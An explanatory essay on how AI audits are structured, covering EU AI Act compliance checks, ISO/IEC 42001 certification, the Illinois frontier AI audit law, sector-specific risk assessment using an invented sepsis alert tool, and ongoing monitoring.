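# How AI audits are organised: compliance checks, sector-specific risk assessment and ongoing monitoring

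## What an AI audit is and the three parts it is divided into

An AI audit is a structured assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, with a reported finding. Regulators use audits to check whether a system complies with the law, companies commission them to find and reduce risks in their own products, and campaign groups carry them out to inform the public. Some audits are compulsory. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) cites New York City's Local Law 144, which requires an independent audit where companies use AI to inform employment decisions. Others are a commercial service sold by accounting firms such as Deloitte and KPMG.

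The word "audit" is much older than AI and came to the field from several others. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces it to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and dates modern financial auditing to 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to give investors audited accounts. Safety auditors in workplaces, food plants and aviation compare what a business does with its own policies and legal duties. Social scientists use the word for a kind of field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, answered job advertisements with invented résumés that differed in the applicant's name, and those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a call back. Researchers use much the same method when they change one feature of an AI system's input and compare the outputs. Because the word has so many meanings, a buyer learns very little from the claim alone that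 a system has been audited.

### The four elements of an audit

Stricter definitions of an audit usually start from the vocabulary of ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and using it to judge how far the audit criteria are met. An audit therefore needs a subject, criteria, evidence and a finding.

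In the invented example used here, a company sells hospitals a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool reads each patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results from the electronic record, computes a risk score, and alerts a nurse when the score passes a threshold. The company is the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. A hospital that uses the tool is a deployer.

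The subject of an audit can be the tool itself, the company, the company's procedure for approving new versions, or a combination of these. The criteria are the requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They can come from a statute, a published standard, a contract or the company's own policies. Evidence means records, statements of fact and other information that are relevant to the criteria and that the auditor can verify. A sales manager's assurance that the tool "works well" is therefore not evidence unless someone produces the figures to support it. A finding is the result of the comparison, either conformity or nonconformity or, where the criteria come from law, compliance or non-compliance. The auditor reaches a conclusion after considering all the findings.

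ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary, distinguishes between tests, inspections and certificates, terms that people often use interchangeably when discussing audits. A test determines some characteristic of an object by a set procedure. Engineers test the sepsis tool, for example, when they run it on a thousand past patient records and count the sepsis cases it flags. An auditor may later use that count as evidence. An inspection examines an object to decide whether it conforms to detailed requirements or, on the inspector's professional judgement, to general ones. A technician who goes to the ward and confirms that alerts appear on the nurses' screens has inspected the installation. Inspection and audit are similar under these definitions, since both involve comparing an object with requirements. In practice an auditor draws on more kinds of material, including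 tests and inspections.

Certification comes after the audit. An outside body reviews the results and issues a statement that the object has met the specified requirements. According to ISO/IEC, this statement does not by itself provide any legal guarantee. An audit can also end without a certificate, for example in a report that lists faults. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) warn against confusing auditing with certification, because certification also needs separate standards fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

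### First-, second- and third-party audits

Auditors also differ in their relation to the organisation under audit. In a first-party audit, the organisation examines itself, as when the sepsis company's quality department reviews its own testing records. Under ISO/IEC definitions, an audit is still first-party if an outside consultant does the work on the company's behalf and under its control. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in using the product, as when a hospital examines the company before signing a contract. In a third-party audit, the auditor is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product.

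Regulators are hard to place in this scheme. ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party, while ISO/IEC give regulators who protect consumers as an example of a second party, because they represent users. The label matters less than who pays the auditor, who controls the work and who gains from a favourable result.

More independent auditors tend to have less access to the company they audit. Internal auditors can see how a company really works, but Mökander and colleagues warn of collusion and of managers who ignore recommendations that threaten the business. External auditors are more credible, but privacy and intellectual property rights often keep relevant material from them. For large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, the 2023 article favours external audits. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reserve the term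 "frontier AI auditing" for third-party audits, based on deep and secure access to non-public information, of developers whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Under that definition, a company's review of itself is an assessment, not a frontier AI audit, although ISO would call it an internal audit.

### Compliance audits and risk audits

In a compliance audit, the auditor compares a system or an organisation with standards or regulations set in advance. In a risk audit, the auditor asks open-ended questions about how a system works to find and control what could go wrong. Mökander and colleagues draw this distinction for language models, but it existed earlier in accounting. According to Mökander, financial auditors originally checked past transactions against a baseline, and since the 1980s clients have also expected them to examine a firm's processes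 and identify business risks.

A compliance auditor of the sepsis tool might check that the company's documentation names the patient groups in the training data. A risk auditor might spend a night shift on the ward and ask what happens when an alert arrives and no nurse is free to respond. Patients could die because a night shift is understaffed, even though regulations may not mention understaffing.

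Compliance audits make it easier to identify and penalise the developers of harmful or illegal systems, but they depend on adequate rules. Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar think such rules are infeasible for generative AI because developers can adapt one model to many uses and it may have abilities that nobody planned, so no set of standards will cover even most of the harms. Their argument applies less to the sepsis tool, which does one job in one kind of place. Rule-writers can foresee much of what might go wrong with it, though not everything.

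Open-ended work, which looks for problems nobody has thought of yet, can still count as an audit if it compares the system with a general requirement set in advance. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, hold that auditing by definition requires a predefined baseline, and ISO/IEC likewise expect the requirements to exist before the audit begins. ISO/IEC allow requirements to be either detailed or general, and "the tool must not expose patients on this ward to unacceptable risk" is a general one. The auditor can compare the tool with that requirement, but must first work out what the risks are and what the hospital can accept. Such audits therefore rely much more on judgement, and two competent auditors may well disagree.

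### The three parts

An AI audit can be divided into three parts. A compliance check compares a system or organisation with fixed rules that are common to many systems, whatever their field. A prominent example is the EU's conformity assessment, which a provider must complete before sale. A sector-specific risk assessment examines the open questions of what harm a system could do in one field of use, such as medicine or lending, and whether the risk is acceptable there. Ongoing monitoring collects and reviews evidence after release, with set triggers for action, because systems and their surroundings change. Mökander and colleagues observe that most existing AI audits are done only once or at intervals, and such audits give little assurance about a system that continues to learn or that shows new abilities in use.

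| | Compliance check | Sector-specific risk assessment | Ongoing monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the system and its provider meet the common rules? | What harm could the system do in this field, and is the risk acceptable? | Is the system still working within its limits? |
| Object | The provider's procedures and the system's general properties | The system in one use, with its users and the people it affects | The system in operation, its inputs and its results |
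| Usual evidence | Technical documents, data records, policies, test reports | Tests on data from the field, failure analysis, expert judgement, observation of users | Logs, performance figures, complaints, incident reports |
| Timing | Before release, then at intervals or after a major change | Before use in the field, then for each new use or setting | From release until withdrawal |
| Typical output | A list of conformities and nonconformities, sometimes a certificate | A judgement on acceptability, with conditions of use | Regular reports, and alarms that start a review |

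For the sepsis tool, an auditor doing the compliance check could ask whether the tool records every alert with the time and software version. The sector-specific assessment might cover how many septic patients the tool would miss on this hospital's wards and whether doctors there can accept that number. Staff monitoring the tool might ask whether the share of sepsis cases it catches has fallen since the laboratory replaced its equipment.

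In practice, the three parts overlap more than the table's columns suggest. Medicine, for example, has its own fixed rules, so a sector assessment usually includes some compliance checking. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, describe high-risk systems in the EU as subject to both "horizontal" requirements, which apply across all fields, and domain-specific ones. They add that accountability may call for regular monitoring once a system is in use. An earlier list in *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (Akula and Garibay, 2021) includes the same elements, as general assurance, sector-specific assurance and monitoring, along with certification, governance, insurance and the prediction of unknown risks. Brundage and colleagues, who focus on developers of frontier models, also expect sector-specific risk management and assessments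 of individual deployments to complement their audits.

These works overlap but do not share a scheme for dividing audits. The three-part division describes what audit regimes do in practice. No single body has issued it as a standard or specified what share of an audit each part should take.

### How the parts depend on each other

Much of the material used in the other two parts exists because of the compliance check. A provider that expects one has to write down what the system is for, what data went into it and how it performed in tests, and has to make the system keep logs. The hospital's assessors need the statement of intended use to tell whether the company designed the sepsis tool for children as well as adults. If the tool later misses a run of cases, investigators can tell whether the problem began with an update only if the log records the software version. Mökander and colleagues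 note that continuous monitoring requires the provider to have a monitoring plan, and that only an audit of the provider's governance can verify that the plan exists.

The sector assessors then set the limits that the monitoring staff watch. Some limits concern the conditions of use. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues borrow the term "operational design domain" from autonomous driving for the context and conditions in which a system is designed to operate safely, including its place, users, data sources and task. For the sepsis tool, the domain might be adult patients on general wards, which excludes the children's ward and intensive care. Other limits concern performance. Suppose the assessors accept the tool on condition that it flags at least 80 of every 100 sepsis cases and raises no more than five false alarms for each true one. Monitoring staff can then track these figures and know when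 they must act, which they could not know if the assessors had approved the tool only in general terms.

Even a good log of alerts doesn't show which cases the tool missed, because a missed case triggers no alert. To count the misses, the hospital has to compare the log with the diagnoses that doctors eventually made.

Suppose that after half a year the tool catches only 68 cases in 100, and the staff trace the fall to the new laboratory equipment, which reports one blood value in a different unit. This reopens both earlier parts of the audit. The compliance auditor has to check whether the company's procedures required hospitals to report such changes, and whether the technical documents are still accurate. The sector assessors have to decide whether the hospital may keep using the tool while the company repairs it, given that nurses may have come to rely on the alerts.

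Certification has long included surveillance, which ISO/IEC define as the systematic repetition of assessment activities to keep a statement of conformity valid. If the object no longer meets the requirements, the body that issued the statement can suspend or withdraw it. Brundage and colleagues want something faster for frontier AI, where a conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state its assumptions and lapse automatically once a key assumption fails. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture periodically, carry out extra reviews after events such as a new release or a serious incident, and leave whatever changes quickly to automated monitoring. Unlike in ordinary surveillance, a finding would expire without anyone having to decide to revoke it. That could be awkward for a hospital, which would need a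 fallback because a lapsed finding on a working tool might leave the ward without any warnings.

### Other ways to divide an audit

Scaramuzza and colleagues instead sort audits by their baseline into technical, legal and ethical ones. They acknowledge that these categories overlap, since auditors usually need technical evidence to settle a legal question.

The best-developed alternative in this literature is the division into governance, model and application audits, which the 2023 article on language models introduced and Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar extended to generative AI. In a governance audit, the auditor examines the provider's procedures, accountability structures and quality management. In a model audit, the auditor assesses the model's capabilities and limitations after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a particular product. In an application audit, the auditor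 examines whether the intended function of a product built on the model is legal and how the product affects users over time. The results of each audit inform the others. For example, the application auditor can use the limitations recorded in a model audit to decide what to look for, and the provider can use logs from the application to revise the model. This scheme divides audits by stage of the supply chain, whereas the three parts described above divide them by the kind of question, so the two can be used together. If the sepsis company had built its tool on a language model bought from another firm, that firm would undergo the governance audit, its model the model audit, and the sepsis tool the application audit. Compliance checks and continuous monitoring would concentrate on the tool.

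## The case for common compliance checks as the core of an audit

When two auditors disagree about whether the sepsis tool is acceptably safe on a given ward, neither can easily prove the other wrong. People who want compliance checks at the core of an audit consider this the main problem. They want auditors to compare every system with one published set of requirements, so that the finding depends on the evidence and much less on the auditor.

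Common compliance checks make audit results comparable. Suppose two companies sell software that sorts job applications. If both must describe their training data and test results under the same headings, an employer can compare the two descriptions side by side. If each company picks its own auditor and criteria, the employer mostly learns that each considers its own product satisfactory. Common requirements are also meant to stop a company that pays for careful testing from losing customers to a cheaper rival that skipped it. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* includes "equal conditions of competition" and a level playing field, particularly for small and medium-sized firms, among the aims of common standards.

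Fixed rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can establish in an afternoon that a system keeps no logs, and the company will have little to argue about, whereas proving that a company took too little care may take expert witnesses and several years. Under the EU's AI Act, the general law on AI that entered into force on 1 August 2024, a provider that breaches its duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would struggle to defend a fine of that size in court unless the rule existed before the breach.

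The last advantage is lower cost, because a provider can use one set of documents in all 27 EU countries. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, describes the Act's rules as horizontal and says they should give a consistent and high level of protection. It also requires the Commission to request standards that would help companies comply with the AI Act and EU product laws at the same time. Legislators expect these standards to reduce duplicate testing and paperwork and to lower costs, above all for small firms and start-ups.

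These advantages all depend on definite requirements. If a rule requires only "appropriate" accuracy, the auditor has to decide what is appropriate, and the two auditors on the ward can disagree again. The AI Act is the most developed attempt to avoid this.

### The EU procedure for high-risk systems

The procedure is easiest to follow with one of the two invented companies, which sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

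The company must first classify its system. An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I and needs third-party assessment under that law. The sepsis tool would probably qualify as a medical device of this kind. Or it may have one of the uses listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, so the company's product belongs in Annex III.

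Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but software that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption never applies to systems that profile people. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but must document its reasoning before sale, show it to national authorities on request, and register the system in a public EU database. Without registration, an authority might never learn that a company had exempted itself. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register, which legislators consider crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

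Once the company has classified its system as high-risk, it must meet the requirements of Articles 9 to 15.

| Article | What the provider must do | What an auditor of the CV software might find |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Nobody considered applicants with gaps in their careers |
| 10 | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and examine it for bias | All the training data came from one industry, but the company sells to every industry |
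| 11 | Write technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date | The documents describe last year's version |
| 12 | Make the system log events automatically | The logs do not show which version ranked an applicant |
| 13 | Give deployers clear instructions, including the system's limitations | The instructions omit the lower accuracy on CVs in other languages |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee and override it | Recruiters cannot see the applicants whom the system ranked last |
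| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Nobody tested CVs with hidden text that raises the score |

Some of these findings are easier to defend than others. Anyone can check whether the log shows the version, but the company could argue at length about whether its data was "sufficiently representative" or its accuracy "appropriate", and the Act gives no figures to settle either question. Legislators left that work to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards whose followers are presumed to meet the law.

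The company also needs a quality management system under Article 17, meaning written policies, procedures and instructions for designing, testing and changing its products, handling data, keeping records and assigning responsibility to managers and staff. The system must also cover the monitoring and incident reporting that Articles 72 and 73 require after release. Under the amended Act, the requirements are lighter for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked enterprises may comply with parts of Article 17 in a simplified manner, and the Commission must produce a shorter documentation form that outside assessors must accept.

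The technical documentation then brings the evidence together. Its contents, listed in Annex IV, include the system's intended purpose, design and development, the origin of its data, its test results and the standards the provider applied. The provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. Article 11 requires that authorities can use the file to assess compliance, so readers should be able to check the provider's claims without having taken part in the development.

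### Which providers may assess themselves

Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment. Under internal control, the provider carries it out. Otherwise, a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has authorised to do this, examines the quality management system and the technical documentation.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
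| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including employment, education and credit | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems in Annex III | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, Section A | Whoever assesses the product under its own law, with the AI requirements as part of that assessment | 2 August 2028 |

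Common specifications are technical rules that the European Commission can adopt itself where suitable standards are missing. According to the Commission's *Article 43* page, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities intend to use.

The company with the CV software falls in the first row, so it assesses itself. Under Annex VI it must verify that its quality management system meets Article 17, use the technical documentation to judge whether the product meets Articles 9 to 15, and confirm that its development process and monitoring plan match that documentation. No outsider has to check this before the product goes on sale. This kind of first-party audit is the normal route for most uses the EU considers high-risk, including those that affect who gets a job or a loan.

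A notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation, and afterwards keeps the quality management system under surveillance, according to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page. It can ask for further tests or run its own, and in some circumstances it can obtain access to the trained model. Assessors need to specialise even under common rules, because a notified body may assess only the types of system for which the state has designated it. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 introduced a list of codes for these designations, which separate biometric systems from products and distinguish between underlying technologies.

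Manufacturers of products in the last row can sometimes assess themselves under the product law. Those that put AI in the product keep that option only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI requirements.

People who want enforceable audits defend self-assessment because the provider has to commit itself in writing. After the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity taking responsibility for compliance, puts the CE mark on the product and registers it in the EU database. An authority that later receives complaints from rejected applicants can demand the provider's file and compare it with the product. This only works if authorities read the files, and the Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to read them before an authority asks for them. Article 43(6) allows the Commission to tighten the rule by bringing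 points 2 to 8 of Annex III under the notified-body procedure.

The assessment covers the system as it was when assessed. VDE, a German technical association, notes that a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. If the company planned from the start to retrain its ranking model every quarter within set limits, it could do so under the original assessment.

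### Dates after the 2026 amendment

Legislators originally wanted these duties to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in Annex I products a year later. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Their stated reason was that standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the competent authorities, and that these delays would have made compliance much more expensive.

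Systems already on the market are exempt for longer. The Act applies to a high-risk system first sold before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under the amended rules, selling one unit before that date is enough to qualify the model for this exemption. If the company lawfully sells a single copy of its CV software in November 2027, it can go on selling new copies of the same model for years without a conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For everyone else, the rule creates a reason to launch early and then put off improvements.

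In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) describes the amendment's changes as "more cosmetic than real" and considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive. If so, common rules are more burdensome than their supporters expect, regardless of when they take effect. Legislators concede that the burden has been heavier than expected but attribute it to the missing standards and assessment bodies. No provider has yet had to complete the procedure, so it is too early to tell who is right or to show from experience that the procedure makes AI systems easier to compare.

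### The state of harmonised standards

The European Commission requests a harmonised standard, and the European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, draft and approve it. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that it then reviews the standard and, if the review is positive, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, providers that follow the standard can rely on the presumption of conformity for the requirements it covers. They may use another method, but must then show for themselves that it satisfies the law.

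Work on harmonised standards for the AI Act has gone slowly. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the standards organisations missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August 2025, but they missed that too. By October 2026 one harmonised standard was available and the rest were still in development.

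The only available standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC published a draft in October 2025 and adopted the final text in July 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the standard became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal. It is not specific to any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). A bank and a maker of exam-scoring software can both use it.

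EN 18286 offers supporters of common checks much of what they want. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* describes it as translating legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, similarly describes the draft's controls on governance, documentation and evidence as ones that organisations can implement and audit. Article 17 requires procedures for testing, and the standard gives auditors a list of what those procedures must contain.

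However, EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity only with the duty to have a quality management system. The company with the CV software can now show in a standard way that it has a procedure for measuring accuracy, but it and its auditor still have no harmonised standard for which measure to use or how to decide whether the result is good enough. This gap matters most for providers of biometric systems, who may assess themselves only if they have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the relevant requirements. Unless some appear before December 2027, all these providers will need a notified body.

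The standards organisations have also been criticised for how they work, because standards give practical meaning to a public law but are written by experts in committees that few outsiders follow. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness matters for comparability as well as for democracy. If the industry has written a threshold to suit itself, every product may pass, and the results are then useless for comparing products.

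### What ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers

Companies that want an outside audit before the EU's duties apply often turn to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation controls its development or use of AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect people and society, carry out internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data quality and system documentation. The organisation decides which it needs and must justify any it leaves out.

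Certification follows the general rules for management systems in another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. The first audit has two stages. In stage one, auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit. For example, they check whether it has defined the scope of its management system and completed an internal audit. In stage two, they examine whether people follow the procedures and whether the procedures work. Someone who did not take part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate.

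Auditors cannot look at everything, so they take samples. Suppose the sepsis company has 12 AI products and makes about 200 changes to them each year. The audit team might choose three products and 15 changes, and follow each from the first risk assessment to the manager's approval. They would also interview some engineers to see whether their accounts match the records. If two of the 15 changes went out without approval, the team would report a nonconformity, and the company would have to find the cause and correct it. A clean result means the auditors found no such failures in the sample, but there could still be some among the other 185 or so changes.

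A certificate lasts three years. Auditors make a surveillance visit at least once in each of the two calendar years between full audits, and the first must be within 12 months of the decision to certify. These visits are shorter than full audits and cover part of the management system, complaints, important changes and what the organisation has done about earlier nonconformities. If the organisation wants to renew, the auditors carry out a new full audit before the certificate expires.

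Certifiers are themselves subject to ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, which adds requirements for AI. The newer standard covers the knowledge of AI that audit teams need and how certifiers calculate the time an audit takes. These requirements protect buyers, because certifiers compete for clients and can most easily lower their prices by sending fewer or less qualified people for fewer days. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also forbids certifiers from advising clients on the management systems they certify.

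The certificate covers an organisation's processes, not how any model behaves. The auditors may well read the sepsis tool's test report, but they do so to check whether the company tested the tool as its procedure required and whether the right person approved the result. If the company decided that catching 60 of every 100 sepsis cases was acceptable, gave its reasons, and the tool then caught 61, its records could be in perfect order. Judging whether 61 is enough for patients takes medical knowledge that an auditor of management systems may not have. Buyers should also read the scope on the certificate, since a company can certify one division and leave out the one that made the product they want.

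An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also does not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, describes EN 18286 as a "home-grown European Standard", which the European committee wrote because ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully align with the Act. The two differ partly in purpose, since ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI responsibly, while a quality management system under Article 17 exists to make each high-risk product comply with the law. A company with the certificate will already have done some of the work for EN 18286, but the certificate is not a substitute for that standard.

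### The annual audit in Illinois

The clearest US example of a compulsory compliance audit for AI developers is the one required by Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The act addresses the catastrophic risks that frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, might pose.

Illinois requires frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just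 above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, a far weaker deterrent than the 3% in the EU.

The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act. Much of the result will depend on the frontier AI framework, a document that each large developer has to write, publish and update every year. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the framework must address how catastrophic risks are assessed and mitigated, cybersecurity, internal governance, third-party evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company. Developers must also publish transparency reports before they deploy new or substantially modified models, and report critical safety incidents. The summary lists rules on the auditor's access and on reporting, retaining and publishing the audit results.

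As DLA Piper (2026) explains, developers have to implement and comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. An auditor can therefore find against a company that promised to test every new model for help with biological weapons and then released one without the test. But because developers write their own promises, a company that promises only a brief review and carries it out may get as good a report as one that promises thorough testing and does it. The law sets the topics a framework must cover but leaves much of the content to the developers, so a reader who wants to compare two audit results will have to compare the two frameworks first.

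Supporters can point to how much the states' laws have in common. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared template, with the Illinois law closely following the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A developer that has prepared its documents for one state has done most of the preparation for all three. Illinois also prevents its cities and counties from adding different AI rules. The audit is the main departure from the template. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as part of a wider shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

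It is less clear who will do the verifying. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". Auditors of frontier AI so far have little of the common training, licensing and past practice that financial auditors have. Supporters of common rules might answer that professions tend to form after there is demand for them, and that a legal duty creates that demand. The first audits, in 2028, could still be uneven.

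### Late criteria and general-purpose models

A serious objection to common compliance checks is that auditors cannot start them until the criteria exist, and experts need years to agree on criteria. In the EU, the standards for high-risk systems missed two deadlines and legislators then postponed the law, while AI developers continued their work.

Supporters usually reply that a baseline can be revised and is better than none. This reply has some merit. Legislators amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force. Standards can change without a new law, and the Commission can adopt common specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver. Some criteria also go out of date slowly. A requirement to log the software version, or to name the person who approved a release, makes sense for almost any kind of AI, which may be one reason the standard on quality management was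 the first to appear.

But a later revision won't undo all the damage from delay. Because of the exemption for systems already on the market, each month of postponement adds products that may never undergo a conformity assessment. The still-missing criteria are also the ones most directly related to harm, such as how to measure accuracy or bias. For at least the next year, an auditor in the EU will have a much stronger basis for criticising a company's procedures than its product.

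General-purpose models raise a further difficulty, because Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar's argument that no set of standards could cover most of the harms from generative AI applies fully to them. The EU has not put these models through the procedure in Article 43, which is for systems with a high-risk use. Their providers have separate duties under the Act, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not yet requested standards for them by October 2026. The Commission refers providers to a code of practice, which it considers comparable to harmonised standards as a practical tool, but following the code gives no presumption of conformity.

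The frameworks in Illinois are one way to avoid this problem. A developer that finds a new dangerous ability in its model can add a test to its framework at the next annual update, without waiting for a committee. This keeps the criteria current and suited to the model, but they differ between developers, so the audits lose some of the comparability that common rules were meant to provide. It seems hard to keep criteria both current and comparable when the technology changes this fast. Legislators could keep some comparability by setting a few minimum tests for all developers and leaving the rest to the frameworks.

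Even a minimal baseline strengthens the auditor's position, though. A frontier developer that volunteers for an audit can decide what the auditor sees and end the arrangement if it dislikes the result. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an auditor every year and follow statutory rules on access and publication. If it refuses, the attorney general can act on the violation without having to prove that any of its models is dangerous.

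## The case for sector-specific risk assessment as the core of an audit

An auditor who finds that a provider kept no logs has proved a violation, but still does not know whether the system is likely to hurt anyone. Supporters of making sector-specific risk assessment the core of an audit think that auditors should spend most of their time on likely harm, and that nobody can judge it without knowing what the system is for. A language model that occasionally invents a detail is a nuisance when it drafts a party invitation, but one invented detail could kill a patient if a doctor uses the same model to summarise their allergies.

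A system's technical sophistication is a poor guide to its risk. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, gives its examiners the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions, which could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting (OCC, 2026). Rules that sort systems by size or design would probably rank the drafting model as the riskier of the two.

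On this view, people who know the field have to decide how bad an error would be and how many errors users can tolerate. They also have to choose what to compare the system with, which is easy to overlook. A tool that misses 20 of every 100 sepsis cases could still be an improvement if nurses miss more than that without it.

### From intended use to residual risk

Medical device makers have worked this way for decades. ISO 14971, their international standard for risk management, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The method carries over to other fields with few changes. California's SB 813, a bill on AI auditing, lists similar considerations: intended purpose, foreseeable uses and misuses, affected populations, and the severity and likelihood of harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial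 Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026).

Assessors begin with the intended use, and they need a description narrow enough to exclude some uses. For a sepsis alert tool, "supports clinicians" is too broad. "Alerts staff to possible sepsis on adult general wards so that a doctor can examine the patient" excludes use on children's wards and automatic prescribing. The assessors also record foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse skipping a routine check because no alert has sounded. Then they list the people affected, including other patients whose nurse leaves them to answer a false alarm.

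For each hazard they estimate severity and likelihood, choose controls, and estimate the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the controls in place. Suppose that 1,000 patients pass through a ward in a year and 20 of them develop sepsis. Part of the assessment might look like this, with invented figures:

| Hazard | Possible harm | Likelihood | Control | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
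| The tool misses a septic patient | Death or lasting organ damage | 4 of the 20 cases | Nurses continue their routine checks | The tool and the nurses both miss 3 of the 20 |
| The tool raises a false alarm | Needless blood tests or antibiotics | 80 a year | A doctor examines the patient before prescribing | Mostly lost staff time |
| No nurse is free to respond | Late treatment | A few nights a month | The alert goes to a second nurse after ten minutes | Late treatment when both are busy |
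| The laboratory feed stops | Scores computed from old data | Twice a year | The tool stops scoring and displays a warning | No alerts until the repair |

Assessors prefer controls built into the design to controls that depend on somebody's memory. For example, a tool that stops scoring when its data is old is more dependable than one that relies on nurses to follow an instruction in the manual to check the date.

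The last step is to decide whether the benefit justifies the residual risk. If the nurses on this ward recognise 14 of the 20 cases in time without the tool and 17 with it, the tool gets three more patients treated early but raises 80 false alarms. Most doctors would probably accept that. On a ward where nurses already recognise 19 of 20, the tool could help one more patient at most, and the same doctors might well refuse it, even though its technical file and compliance record would be the same on both wards.

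Likelihood is usually the weakest estimate in a risk assessment. Assessors seldom have good data on rare and serious harms, so they rely on experience. As a result, different teams will produce different figures. The people with the most experience also tend to work for the companies that sell the product or the organisations that want to use it.

### Error measures in diagnosis, lending and hiring

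Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the simplest measure of performance, but it can be very misleading. On the ward with 20 septic patients in 1,000, the tool catches 16 cases and raises 80 false alarms. It classifies those 16 patients and 900 patients without sepsis correctly, an accuracy of 91.6%. A tool that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 98%, because it would classify all 980 patients without sepsis correctly, even though it would miss all 20 septic patients.

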